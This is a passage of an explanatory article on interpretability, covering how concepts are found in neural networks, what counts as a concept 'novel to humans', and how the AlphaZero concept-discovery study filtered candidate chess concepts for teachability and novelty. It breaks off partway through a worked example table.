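# Novel concepts in models trained on human text: what "novel" means and how to detect it

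## What is a concept inside a model, and what changes when the model learns from human text?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and how it uses that knowledge. Most of this work looks for concepts that people already know, such as whether a chess program keeps track of king safety. Fewer researchers study whether a network holds useful concepts that people lack, and whether people could extract and learn them. They first tried this on game-playing programs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they learn mainly from human-written text.

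"Concept" has many definitions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define it as a unit of knowledge. They use "knowledge" to mean information that helps with a task. For example, a person who knows what a beak is can use that to identify birds. The unit is minimal, meaning it contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they test whether one agent can pass the concept to another. If the second agent then does better at the task, the concept is useful and self-contained.

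### Activations, directions and the linearity assumption

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for its input. These numbers also work as coordinates, so a layer with 4,000 of them places every input at a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, which researchers call the layer's latent space. Inputs that the network treats alike are close together in this space.

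A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses furriness as its example. As a toy version, suppose a layer has only two activations and the direction for furriness is (0.6, 0.8). A sentence about a kitten gives the activations (3, 4), and a sentence about income tax gives (4, −3). A sentence's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The kitten sentence gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the tax sentence gets 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The combination of the two activations represents furriness, and neither does so alone, which is why the tax sentence can score lower even though its first activation is higher.

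Such a direction is easy to compute from labelled examples. Researchers collect inputs with and without the concept, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) describes a "concept activation vector" in these terms. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrated its use in a 2022 talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). In her example, researchers can use a direction for "striped" to test whether an image classifier's "zebra" label depends on stripes. The method locates human concepts in models, but because people have to supply the labelled examples, it can't on its own find a concept that nobody has.

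All of this assumes that concepts are directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts that take another form. Some of the early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so a single gender direction connects the words in each pair. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the assumption, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. The strong version looks false, because the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't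 guarantee finding one for another concept or in another model.

Two other cases in the survey bear on novelty. In one, researchers trained a small model on move records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at reading off whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99 per cent accurate at reading off whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board along directions, but not in the terms the researchers first chose. In the other case, researchers looked in two language models for linear representations of facts that link two things, such as a country and its capital. They found these representations for pairs that often occur together in text, but not for pairs that seldom do, such as a company and its chief executive. This is a reason for caution about novel concepts, since human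 text can hardly mention them often by name.

### Finding features and describing them

Researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for directions without deciding in advance what they should mean. They need one because of superposition. Networks appear to represent more things than a layer has numbers by packing in many directions that are nearly at right angles, so a single number in the layer helps represent many unrelated things. An SAE is a small second network meant to separate these directions. Its first half turns the activations x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Its second half rebuilds x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where b is a constant and each d is a direction, called a feature. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt x. It also penalises the total size of the terms f₁d₁, f₂d₂ and so on, which pushes most of the f's to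 zero on any given input. The procedure does not check whether a feature matches a concept, human or otherwise, and SAEs have known faults, such as splitting one concept over several features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set that feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This change in output is evidence that the feature helps produce the model's behaviour, whereas a feature that is only known to activate near a topic may be a by-product. SAE collections now exist for several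 families of open models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*).

Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so researchers have a language model describe them, which is called automated labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) run an SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a language model 40 short passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description. To test the description, they give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the feature. In their worked example, the passages include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the label begins "Prepositions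 and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. Such test scores can mislead, because *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule that ignores the label can beat the language-model scorers on one common test. A more basic problem for detecting novelty is that the label is written in existing words, often just one or two sentences, whether or not existing words fit the feature.

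### Machine concepts and human concepts

In the same talk, a 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Kim drew two overlapping sets, M for what machines represent and H for what humans represent. Schut and colleagues call the part of M outside the overlap M − H. They argue that most interpretability researchers have tried to fit M into the overlap, and that what people could learn from machines lies in M − H.

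The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, who found it very strange. AlphaGo won the game and later the match. Kim places move 37 in the machine-only region. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) are more cautious in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They write that AlphaGo may have had a general concept, some pattern it recognised on the board, that led to the move, and that nobody yet understands what that concept was.

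The caution is right, because a move is a single action and a concept would explain many actions. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet possess. A program could find move 37 using ordinary concepts if it calculated further ahead than any human can. They set computing power aside and call the other two sources together "super-human knowledge". A narrower usage is more helpful for testing. A novel concept is one that the model holds and that is absent from a stated human baseline, meaning whatever stands in for H in the test, such as a collection of games or texts. A superhuman concept is a novel concept that also supports performance beyond that of the best humans. Many novel concepts could be useless to people or quirks of one network.

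The boundary between the sets is not sharp either. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. Their example is a single network unit that tracked the sentiment of reviews reasonably well. Researchers called it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to forget that what it tracks probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in systematic ways. If so, novelty is a matter of degree, and anyone testing for it has to specify how much difference is required.

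### When the training data is the human record

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues could therefore use records of human games as an independent comparison when they filtered AlphaZero's concepts for novelty. But Kim's team had earlier found that the network still develops many familiar chess concepts, such as giving check, as it trains. AlphaZero had no human play to copy, so where it agrees with humans, the likely reason is the game itself.

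A language model's training data is not separate from the human writing with which researchers compare its concepts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in text. Nearly all of that text comes from people, in forms such as books, articles, forum posts and computer code. If a researcher then finds that a concept in the model matches one in human writing, they can infer little from the match about where the model's concept came from. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because learning to predict what people write shaped everything the model represents.

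M may contain concepts that are not in H. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the model learns a distinction if and only if it improves predictions, whether or not any person has noticed it. They expect some features to match no human concept. Text can also contain evidence of regularities that none of its writers noticed, as when thousands of separate case reports together show a pattern that no single doctor saw. But pretraining rewards a concept only for helping to predict human text, which is different from helping the model beat humans at a task.

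The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from human raters, in which case human judgement is still the source. It can also come from a program that checks whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct, and that signal is not human writing. AlphaGo, which played move 37, is a closer precedent than AlphaZero because it learned to predict the moves of strong human players before it improved by playing against itself. Starting with imitation therefore does not rule out surprising behaviour later. But AlphaGo had an exact score for every game and could play as many games as it had time for, whereas most of what people ask of language models has no comparably good scorer.

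A change made by reinforcement learning need not be a new concept either. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a language model's use of external tools, learned through reinforcement learning, to one feature. The top feature in the study's table has the automated label "LM instructed to use tools for user requests". Programmers would recognise this idea, even though the behaviour was new to that model.

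Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between M and H will remain as models grow, though some people expect it to close. They argue that machines will keep reacting to inputs in ways people cannot follow, and that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap. Their examples of superhuman systems are AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Neither is a language model, so the examples do not settle what happens when the training data is human text.

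That leaves two claims to test. The first is that superhuman concepts are rarer in models that learned from human text than in a program like AlphaZero. The second is that such concepts, where they exist, are harder to isolate in a language model, meaning harder to separate from everything else the model represents and to recognise as new. The number of superhuman concepts a team confirms in a model depends on both how many are present and what share its method catches. If a team confirms ten, the model may hold only those ten, or it may hold a thousand, of which the method catches one in a hundred. Better tools would help in the second case but not in the first, where only a different kind of training could add more.

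How often a concept appears in text may affect both whether a model learns it and whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows it. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE must be to have a separate feature for it. If an SAE has no feature for a concept that is rare in human writing, the model may never have learned the concept, or the SAE may be too small to show it.

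## What can "novel to humans" mean?

Defining a novel concept as one that is absent from a human baseline doesn't specify what counts as absent. A researcher could call an idea new because people have no word for it, because nobody has written it down, or because only a few specialists know it. A medical example that predates language models shows how these meanings differ.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

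In people with Raynaud's syndrome, blood flow to the fingers and toes shuts down, usually in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help them. He got the idea by combining two sets of medical articles. One set reported that fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous. The other reported that some Raynaud's patients have abnormally viscous blood, and that changes like those might help. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations marking the connection.

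Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One literature shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and a person who read both could infer that A might affect C. If the two literatures don't cite each other, and other articles rarely cite them together, perhaps nobody has made the inference. They had seven examples by 1996. In one, Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later reported evidence for a link.

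The fish-oil idea has less support. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took fish oil or olive oil. Among those with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, researchers could no longer bring on an attack at a later visit in five of the 11 patients on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of this trial as support. But Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for later work and found only one more clinical study, which found no significant effect in patients with a related disease. The link could have been new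 in 1986 whether or not it is true.

### Seven senses, with a test for each

In the weakest sense, an idea is novel to humans if they have no word for it. The test is to search dictionaries of specified languages for a word or fixed phrase. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly a warm and cosy feeling in company, for which English has no single word. The example also shows that an unnamed idea need not be new, because Dutch speakers use the concept daily and English speakers can grasp it from a short explanation.

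An idea may also be novel in the sense that nobody has written it down. A researcher can test this by searching the written record, but the search is hard because an author may have described the idea in unexpected terms. Even a perfect search would prove little about what people know, since a family can know for decades which stair creaks without anyone writing it down.

Swanson was interested in ideas that exist in print only as separate pieces. His test is whether the literatures containing the pieces refer to each other. If they do, the idea doesn't qualify, so the test misses some cases, including one of his own later examples. Researchers already had evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, so articles on the drug and on the disease did refer to each other. Swanson and Smalheiser still found separate findings in those literatures that together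 gave an unreported reason to think the drug could worsen patients' cognitive problems.

Some ideas are familiar to specialists but unknown to most other people. Researchers can test for this by asking people inside and outside the specialism to recognise or use the idea. The *zwischenzug*, a surprising chess move played before an expected recapture, is one such idea. A model's concept of it would be new to most people, but many chess manuals explain it.

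People also use knowledge that they cannot state, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. We can detect it when people's behaviour follows a distinction that they can't describe. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and find "an old little lovely house" odd, though few can give the rule for ordering adjectives. Before grammarians wrote the rule down, a search for written statements of it would have found nothing, even though every speaker followed it. This sense of "novel" matters for language models because ordinary text follows such rules everywhere, so a model can learn them from writers who never mention them.

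No direct test can show that an idea is unknown to everyone. Researchers can only rule out the places where they looked. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that they can't know whether a connection has already occurred to somebody, so they check only whether the public record contains printed evidence that someone had noticed it. Asking living people would not be enough either. In 1890, hardly any leading biologist knew the laws of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had published in 1866.

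Finally, an idea may be beyond what people can learn. We can test this by trying to teach it, but if that fails, the teaching may be at fault. Schut thinks that some of a model's knowledge may be inaccessible even to humans taken together. She adds that people differ in background and ability, which makes it more likely that somebody can learn a given concept. Hewitt and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A concept that a beginner can't learn may fall inside a grandmaster's zone, so one learner's failure is weak evidence about what others can learn.

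The fish-oil link gets different verdicts under these senses.

| Sense | Was the link novel in 1985? |
|---|---|
| No word for it | Not in an interesting way, since one ordinary sentence expresses it |
| Never written down | Yes, as far as Swanson could find |
| In print only as separate pieces | Yes |
| Known to some experts but not most | Unclear, because a doctor may have had the idea and not published it |
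| Used without being stated | Unclear, because articles don't show everything that patients ate or doctors advised |
| Unknown to everyone | Unproven, for the same two reasons |
| Beyond what people can learn | No, since a doctor can learn it from one sentence |

The trial shows why some of these entries remain unresolved. The researchers, at Albany Medical College, first reported results in April 1988, and the trial ran for 17 weeks, so they must have had the idea by the end of 1987. They give a physiological reason for the trial, which is that the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. They may have read Swanson or reached the idea on their own, possibly before he did.

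### Which humans?

The set H of what humans represent can cover one person, the best experts or the whole written record. One person is a very weak baseline, because a model trained on millions of documents will have learned much that any given reader doesn't know, such as the grammar of languages the reader doesn't speak. Almost any specialist concept would count as novel against that baseline.

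The best experts and the written record are both much stronger baselines, but each includes knowledge that the other lacks. In 1890, Mendel's laws were in the written record, but nearly all experts were unaware of them. Conversely, an expert may have tacit skills that no book describes. A concept can therefore be novel relative to either baseline but not the other. Taken literally, "unknown to humans" requires the concept to be absent from the written record and unknown to everyone, expert or not.

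Whether an idea counts as novel to humans also depends on the conditions of the test. Schut points out that comparisons between people and machines often test whether a person could solve a task within a limited time, when it may be more relevant to ask whether they could solve it with unlimited time or more information. A grandmaster who misses an idea in a few minutes might find it in a week. If the researcher counts only the quick answers, more of the machine's ideas look new.

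Whether a concept is novel also depends on the date. Swanson's paper reported the fish-oil link in 1986, and the link is presumably still new to many doctors. But a language model trained on medical text from after 1986 may have learned it from that text, so finding the link in the model would not be evidence of discovery.

### New to one mind and new to history

Creativity researchers faced much the same problem earlier. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them (P-creative, for psychological) from ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before (H-creative, for historical). A pupil who notices that adding up consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always gives a square number has made a P-creative discovery but not an H-creative one, because mathematicians have known the result since antiquity. Similarly, when AlphaZero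 developed a concept of giving check, the concept was new to AlphaZero but already known to humans. Even "new to history" needs a baseline, since an idea can be old in one society and new in another that has had no contact with it.

Boden's other distinction, described in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), separates three forms of creativity by how an idea relates to what came before: combinational, exploratory and transformational. Combination puts familiar ideas together in a new way, as Swanson did. Exploration finds untried possibilities within a conceptual space, meaning an established style or set of rules, as when a chess player finds a new line in a known opening. Transformation changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed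 geometries that his rules had excluded.

It can be hard to judge whether a combination of known ideas is novel, as one of Schut's chess examples shows. AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats it. Human players know this trick. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, the advanced pawn leaves the enemy king so exposed that White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Queen sacrifices are also well known, though rare, but Schut considers the planned, strategic use of this one potentially novel. The plan is new if the human baseline contains only the separate ideas, but may not be if the baseline includes everything a strong player could build from them.

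The form also affects how easily people can recognise a new concept in a language model. They can usually describe a combination in existing words, as with the fish-oil link, so a researcher could read an accurate description and still not notice that nobody had made the connection before. A transformation might have no good description in existing words, so its label would be vague or wrong, and a researcher might dismiss it as noise.

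### Superhuman, uninterpretable and unnamed

Novelty is easy to confuse with three other properties. The first is superhuman ability, but many novel concepts do not improve a model's performance. Hewitt and colleagues mention that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer. If an internal distinction causes this behaviour, people probably lack that distinction, and it mostly leads to mistakes.

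A system can also use familiar concepts to outplay every human. Schut observes that AlphaZero gives less weight than human players do to the material value of the pieces, and more to space and piece activity. Chess coaches teach all three concepts, and AlphaZero differs in how much each one counts in a given position. Whether a new weighting is a new concept depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts.

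A direction or feature is uninterpretable when researchers can't work out what it represents. It may represent an unfamiliar concept, or a familiar one that the researchers described badly. In the Othello model, for example, researchers looked for black and white pieces instead of the player's own pieces and the opponent's. The fish-oil link, by contrast, was new but easy to understand.

The lack of a word for a concept is poor evidence that people lack the concept, because they may be able to describe it in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that people already have all the words they need because they can describe any new concept this way. They largely agree that people can do this, but they make a good argument for coining short words anyway, since people can reuse them and combine them with others, as "house" gives "houseboat" and "courthouse".

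### Why the definitions are difficult

All of these tests assume that a researcher can say where one concept stops and another starts. Schut doubts this is straightforward. She notes that calling a concept a unit of knowledge assumes that concepts are concise or minimal, which may not always be justified. In her example, a bicycle's features could be partial curves, tyres or whole wheels, and it isn't obvious which of these a model uses. She settles for defining concepts by their usefulness for a task, accepting some loss of philosophical precision in return for something researchers can test.

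How broadly a concept is described can decide whether it counts as new. A year before Swanson's paper, *Evening Primrose Oil (Efamol) in the Treatment of Raynaud's Phenomenon* (Belch, Shaw and colleagues, 1985) reported a trial of a different oil. Doctors were already treating Raynaud's patients with prostaglandin E1, which they had to give intravenously. Belch and colleagues wanted the body to make more of its own, so they gave patients capsules containing the fatty acid from which the body produces it. Swanson's idea can reasonably be described as "fish oil may help people with Raynaud's", which was new in 1986, or as "fatty acids taken by mouth may help people with Raynaud's", which was already in print.

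Concepts also change. Schut notes that two people can have different internal definitions of something as ordinary as a cat, and that a person's definition shifts with experience, culture and context. Interpretability researchers usually treat a concept in a network as fixed, represented by the same direction on every input. She suggests that a concept's meaning and role may vary with the input, and that a better representation might be a function that takes an input and returns a vector. She also thinks it would be interesting to track how a concept develops during training.

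A model's concept and the human concept it is compared with can both vary across inputs. Suppose a model's concept of risk matches the human one in sentences about insurance but differs from it in sentences about surgery. A researcher who tests only insurance sentences will call the concept familiar, while one who tests only surgery sentences may call it new. Researchers should therefore report which inputs their conclusion covers.

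### A definition that names its baseline

Let B be the set of concepts in the human baseline, and let d(c, b) measure how much a candidate concept c differs from a concept b in B. Then c is novel relative to B if d(c, b) is greater than a chosen threshold for every b in B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fish-oil idea differs from the evening-primrose idea by 0.3 and from every other idea in the baseline by more. The fish-oil idea is then novel at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5.

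A researcher who uses the definition has to say whose knowledge B covers and up to what date. They also have to say what puts a concept in B, since people may have named it, stated it, used it without stating it, or published the pieces from which someone could infer it. Finally, they have to state the threshold and the range of inputs. When studies use the same threshold and measure of difference, adding concepts to B can make a novel concept familiar but never the reverse. For example, a concept that fails the test against one grandmaster's knowledge will also fail against the combined knowledge of all grandmasters, but passing against one grandmaster is only weak evidence that it would pass against all of them.

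The obvious objection is that this makes too much count as novel. With a toddler as the baseline, nearly everything an adult knows is novel. Even a large baseline can exclude almost everything. Wren recorded which of 112,805 medical terms, such as genes, drugs and diseases, appeared together in a set of about 12.9 million article records. He found almost 10.9 million associated pairs, about 0.17 per cent of all possible pairs. If the baseline is the links explicit in these records, more than 99 per cent of possible links would count as novel.

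Counting everything that people could infer from the records as known goes too far the other way. Wren explains that even a term with only a few direct associations is linked to most of the network through one intermediate term. Hardly anything would then count as novel, and the fish-oil link would not either. A sensible baseline lies somewhere between the two, and researchers should state where they judge it to be.

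Part of the objection can be answered. A claim of novelty is only as impressive as its baseline, and if the baseline has to be stated, readers can see that being novel to a toddler means little. A concept must also, by definition, be useful across many inputs, which rules out some trivial cases. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a word for the exact placement of the chairs at one table, which would be too specific for anyone to use much. A model's record of that arrangement wouldn't count as a concept.

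Other trivial concepts still meet the definition. "Animals whose English names have an odd number of letters" applies to many inputs, helps with at least one pointless task and is probably missing from most baselines. It is correct to count this concept as novel, because a concept can be new and worthless. Boden makes the same distinction in a passage quoted in Interalia Magazine's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, where she says that one new idea may be creative while another is "merely new". In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* she predicts that modelling how people generate new ideas will be less difficult for AI than automating the evaluation of those ideas.

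Wren's rankings support her. He ranked the terms connected with Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. When he weighted the connections by how informative they were, it fell to 1,512th. It ranked this low even though his records ran to 2003, well after Swanson had published the link. A novelty filter can remove candidates that people already have, but picking the useful ones from the rest takes a separate test.

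## How did the AlphaZero study test whether a concept was new?

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; earlier preprint 2023) looked for chess concepts that were useful to a player and absent from human games. They computed many candidate concept vectors from AlphaZero's activations. They first discarded those that did not help a weaker network play better, then those that human games seemed to account for. They taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters.

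### Choosing positions

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every legal move, called the policy, and an estimate between −1 and 1 of who will win, called the value. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to try out moves and replies, returning more often to the promising ones. It builds a tree of possible lines of play, each with a value estimate and a visit count. AlphaZero then plays the first move of the best line it found.

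Most chess positions are poor places to look for a new concept because any strong player would make the same move. To find better ones, Schut's team had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of standard openings, then went through the games with two late versions of the program. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and both were stronger than any human. The team kept a position if the two versions preferred different moves and the choice made a meaningful difference to the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions.

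A gap of 75 points is modest. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, counting a draw as half a win (Schut gives 68 per cent, which would need a gap of about 130 points). So where the two versions choose different moves, the difference comes from what AlphaZero learned very late. If a program that beats every human still chooses the wrong move, people may well miss the right one too. But AlphaZero need not learn ideas in the same order as people, and it could have been slow to learn one that any chess coach teaches. Schut and colleagues accept that choosing positions this way doesn't ensure that a concept is new to humans.

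### From lines of play to a concept vector

For each position, the team compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that some concept motivates the chosen plan, such as making the pieces more active, and that this concept is more strongly present along the chosen line. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activations t moves into a rejected one. They looked for a vector v such that

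v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The dot is the score used earlier for furriness. Many vectors can satisfy these inequalities, so the team chose the one whose numbers have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs (|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …). Such a vector tends to be sparse, meaning most of its numbers are zero. The team used sparsity to represent the idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant. The problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

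As a toy example, suppose a layer has three activations. One move into the chosen line they are (2, 1, 3), against (2, 2, 1) in the rejected line. A move later they are (3, 1, 4) against (2, 1, 2). The third activation is higher by 2 in the chosen line both times, while neither of the others is consistently higher. If the chosen line must score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each step, the vector with the smallest total is (0, 0, 0.5). It gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and then 2, and the rejected line 0.5 and then 1. The printed formula doesn't include this minimum difference. Without it, (0, 0, 0) satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible total, so a working program needs some such condition to exclude it.

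One rejected line gives only a few inequalities, so the team added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. They also reversed the inequalities to allow for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary.

The method works reasonably well on concepts that people already know. Schut reports that the team computed vectors from 80 per cent of the examples and checked the inequalities on the rest. For the presence of particular pieces, the inequalities held 95 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. They held 90 to 92 per cent of the time for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles, but only 73 to 77 per cent for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess engine. A random direction would satisfy about half of the inequalities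 on average. Adding a theme's vector to the activations could also improve AlphaZero's choice of moves in puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the direction.

These tests used labelled examples from many positions, but in the search for new concepts, each vector came from the lines of play in a single position. Layer 19, one of the two layers the team searched, has far more activations (16,384) than there are inequalities to satisfy, so a solver will nearly always find a vector that fits, even if it is meaningless. Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to apply to only one position and others to be familiar. Familiar candidates were likely, since *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found many human concepts in the network.

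### The teachability filter

A concept should help with cases the learner has not seen, so the team tried to teach each candidate to a weaker network. From 30,000 positions in AlphaZero's games, they selected the candidate's prototypes, which are positions where the candidate vector gives the chosen line at least as high a score as the rejected line at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into a teaching set and a test set.

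The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The team used the latest saved version that chose the same best move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20 per cent of the candidate concept's test positions. This version could play chess but appeared to lack the concept. An untrained network would have been unsuitable because it could hardly learn chess from a small set of examples. The team trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on the teaching set, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

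Almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help a weak one, so the team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved less on the test prototypes than those trained on the concept's prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach.

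However, students taught with prototypes also did better than students taught with random positions when both were tested on random positions. One explanation is that the prototypes were more instructive in general, perhaps because they involved sharper choices. If so, some of the students' improvement was in general chess skill, and the test doesn't show that all of it came from a single concept.

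The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues give this figure in the same sentence as the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because the lessons didn't help and how many because no saved version lacked the concept clearly enough to serve as the student. Any of the remaining candidates could still be familiar to people, since a student that lacks a textbook idea can learn it from examples as easily as a new one.

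### Counting directions in the two sets of games

To compare AlphaZero's concepts with human chess, the team sampled 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. For each layer, this produced two tables, with a row for each position and a column for each activation.

Schut and colleagues first compared the ranks of the tables. A table's rank is the number of independent directions among its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third row is the sum of the other two. They treat the rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts in a set of games.

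| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 is part of the branch that produces the policy. AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games in layer 19 (about 5 per cent) and 227 more in layer 23 (about 3 per cent). The team chose to look for new concepts in these two layers. In the input, AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer directions than human games. The team included this comparison to check whether AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions, which one might expect to increase the number of directions in the input too.

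However, the input is a weak control because it records separately whether each kind of piece stands on each square. Two sets of games in which the same pieces visit the same squares can have similar ranks at the input, even if one set combines those placements in many more ways. Later layers respond to combinations, so the extra variety could raise the rank there.

The ranks also don't determine which directions the two sets share. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games might have 1,000 directions that human games lack, while human games have 588 that AlphaZero's lack, and the difference in rank would still be 412. The comparison makes it more plausible that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but it can't establish that a particular candidate concept is part of it.

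### The novelty score

The team tested individual candidate concepts with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers. The first direction is the one along which the rows are largest overall. Each later direction is the one along which they are largest among all directions at right angles to the earlier ones. Here h₁, h₂, … are the directions from human games, and a₁, a₂, … are those from AlphaZero's games.

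One can then try to rebuild a concept vector v by adding up multiples of the first k directions from either list. The part of v that remains after the best attempt is the reconstruction error. The novelty score is the error with human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. With squared errors, it is

score(k) = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of a vector's numbers, and each "min" means choosing the multipliers β or γ that make the error as small as possible. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept better. Using the errors without squaring them would change the size of the score but not its sign.

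The result can depend on k, so Schut and colleagues tried various values and accepted a candidate only if its score was positive for every value tried. They used the same number of directions from each set of games, because using every available direction would favour AlphaZero, whose games have the higher rank in these layers. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

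This example uses three activations and three positions from each set of games. The human positions are (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so their directions, from most to least important, are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). AlphaZero's positions are (0, 0, 3), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their directions, in the same order of importance, are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The two candidates are P = (1, 1, 2) and Q = (1, 3, 2).

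With k = 1, the human direction can rebuild only the first number of P. This leaves (0, 1, 2), an error of 1 + 4 = 5. AlphaZero's direction can rebuild only the third number, which leaves (1, 1, 0), an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The score is 5 − 2 = 3. The other results follow the same way.

| Candidate | k | Human error | AlphaZero error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| P | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
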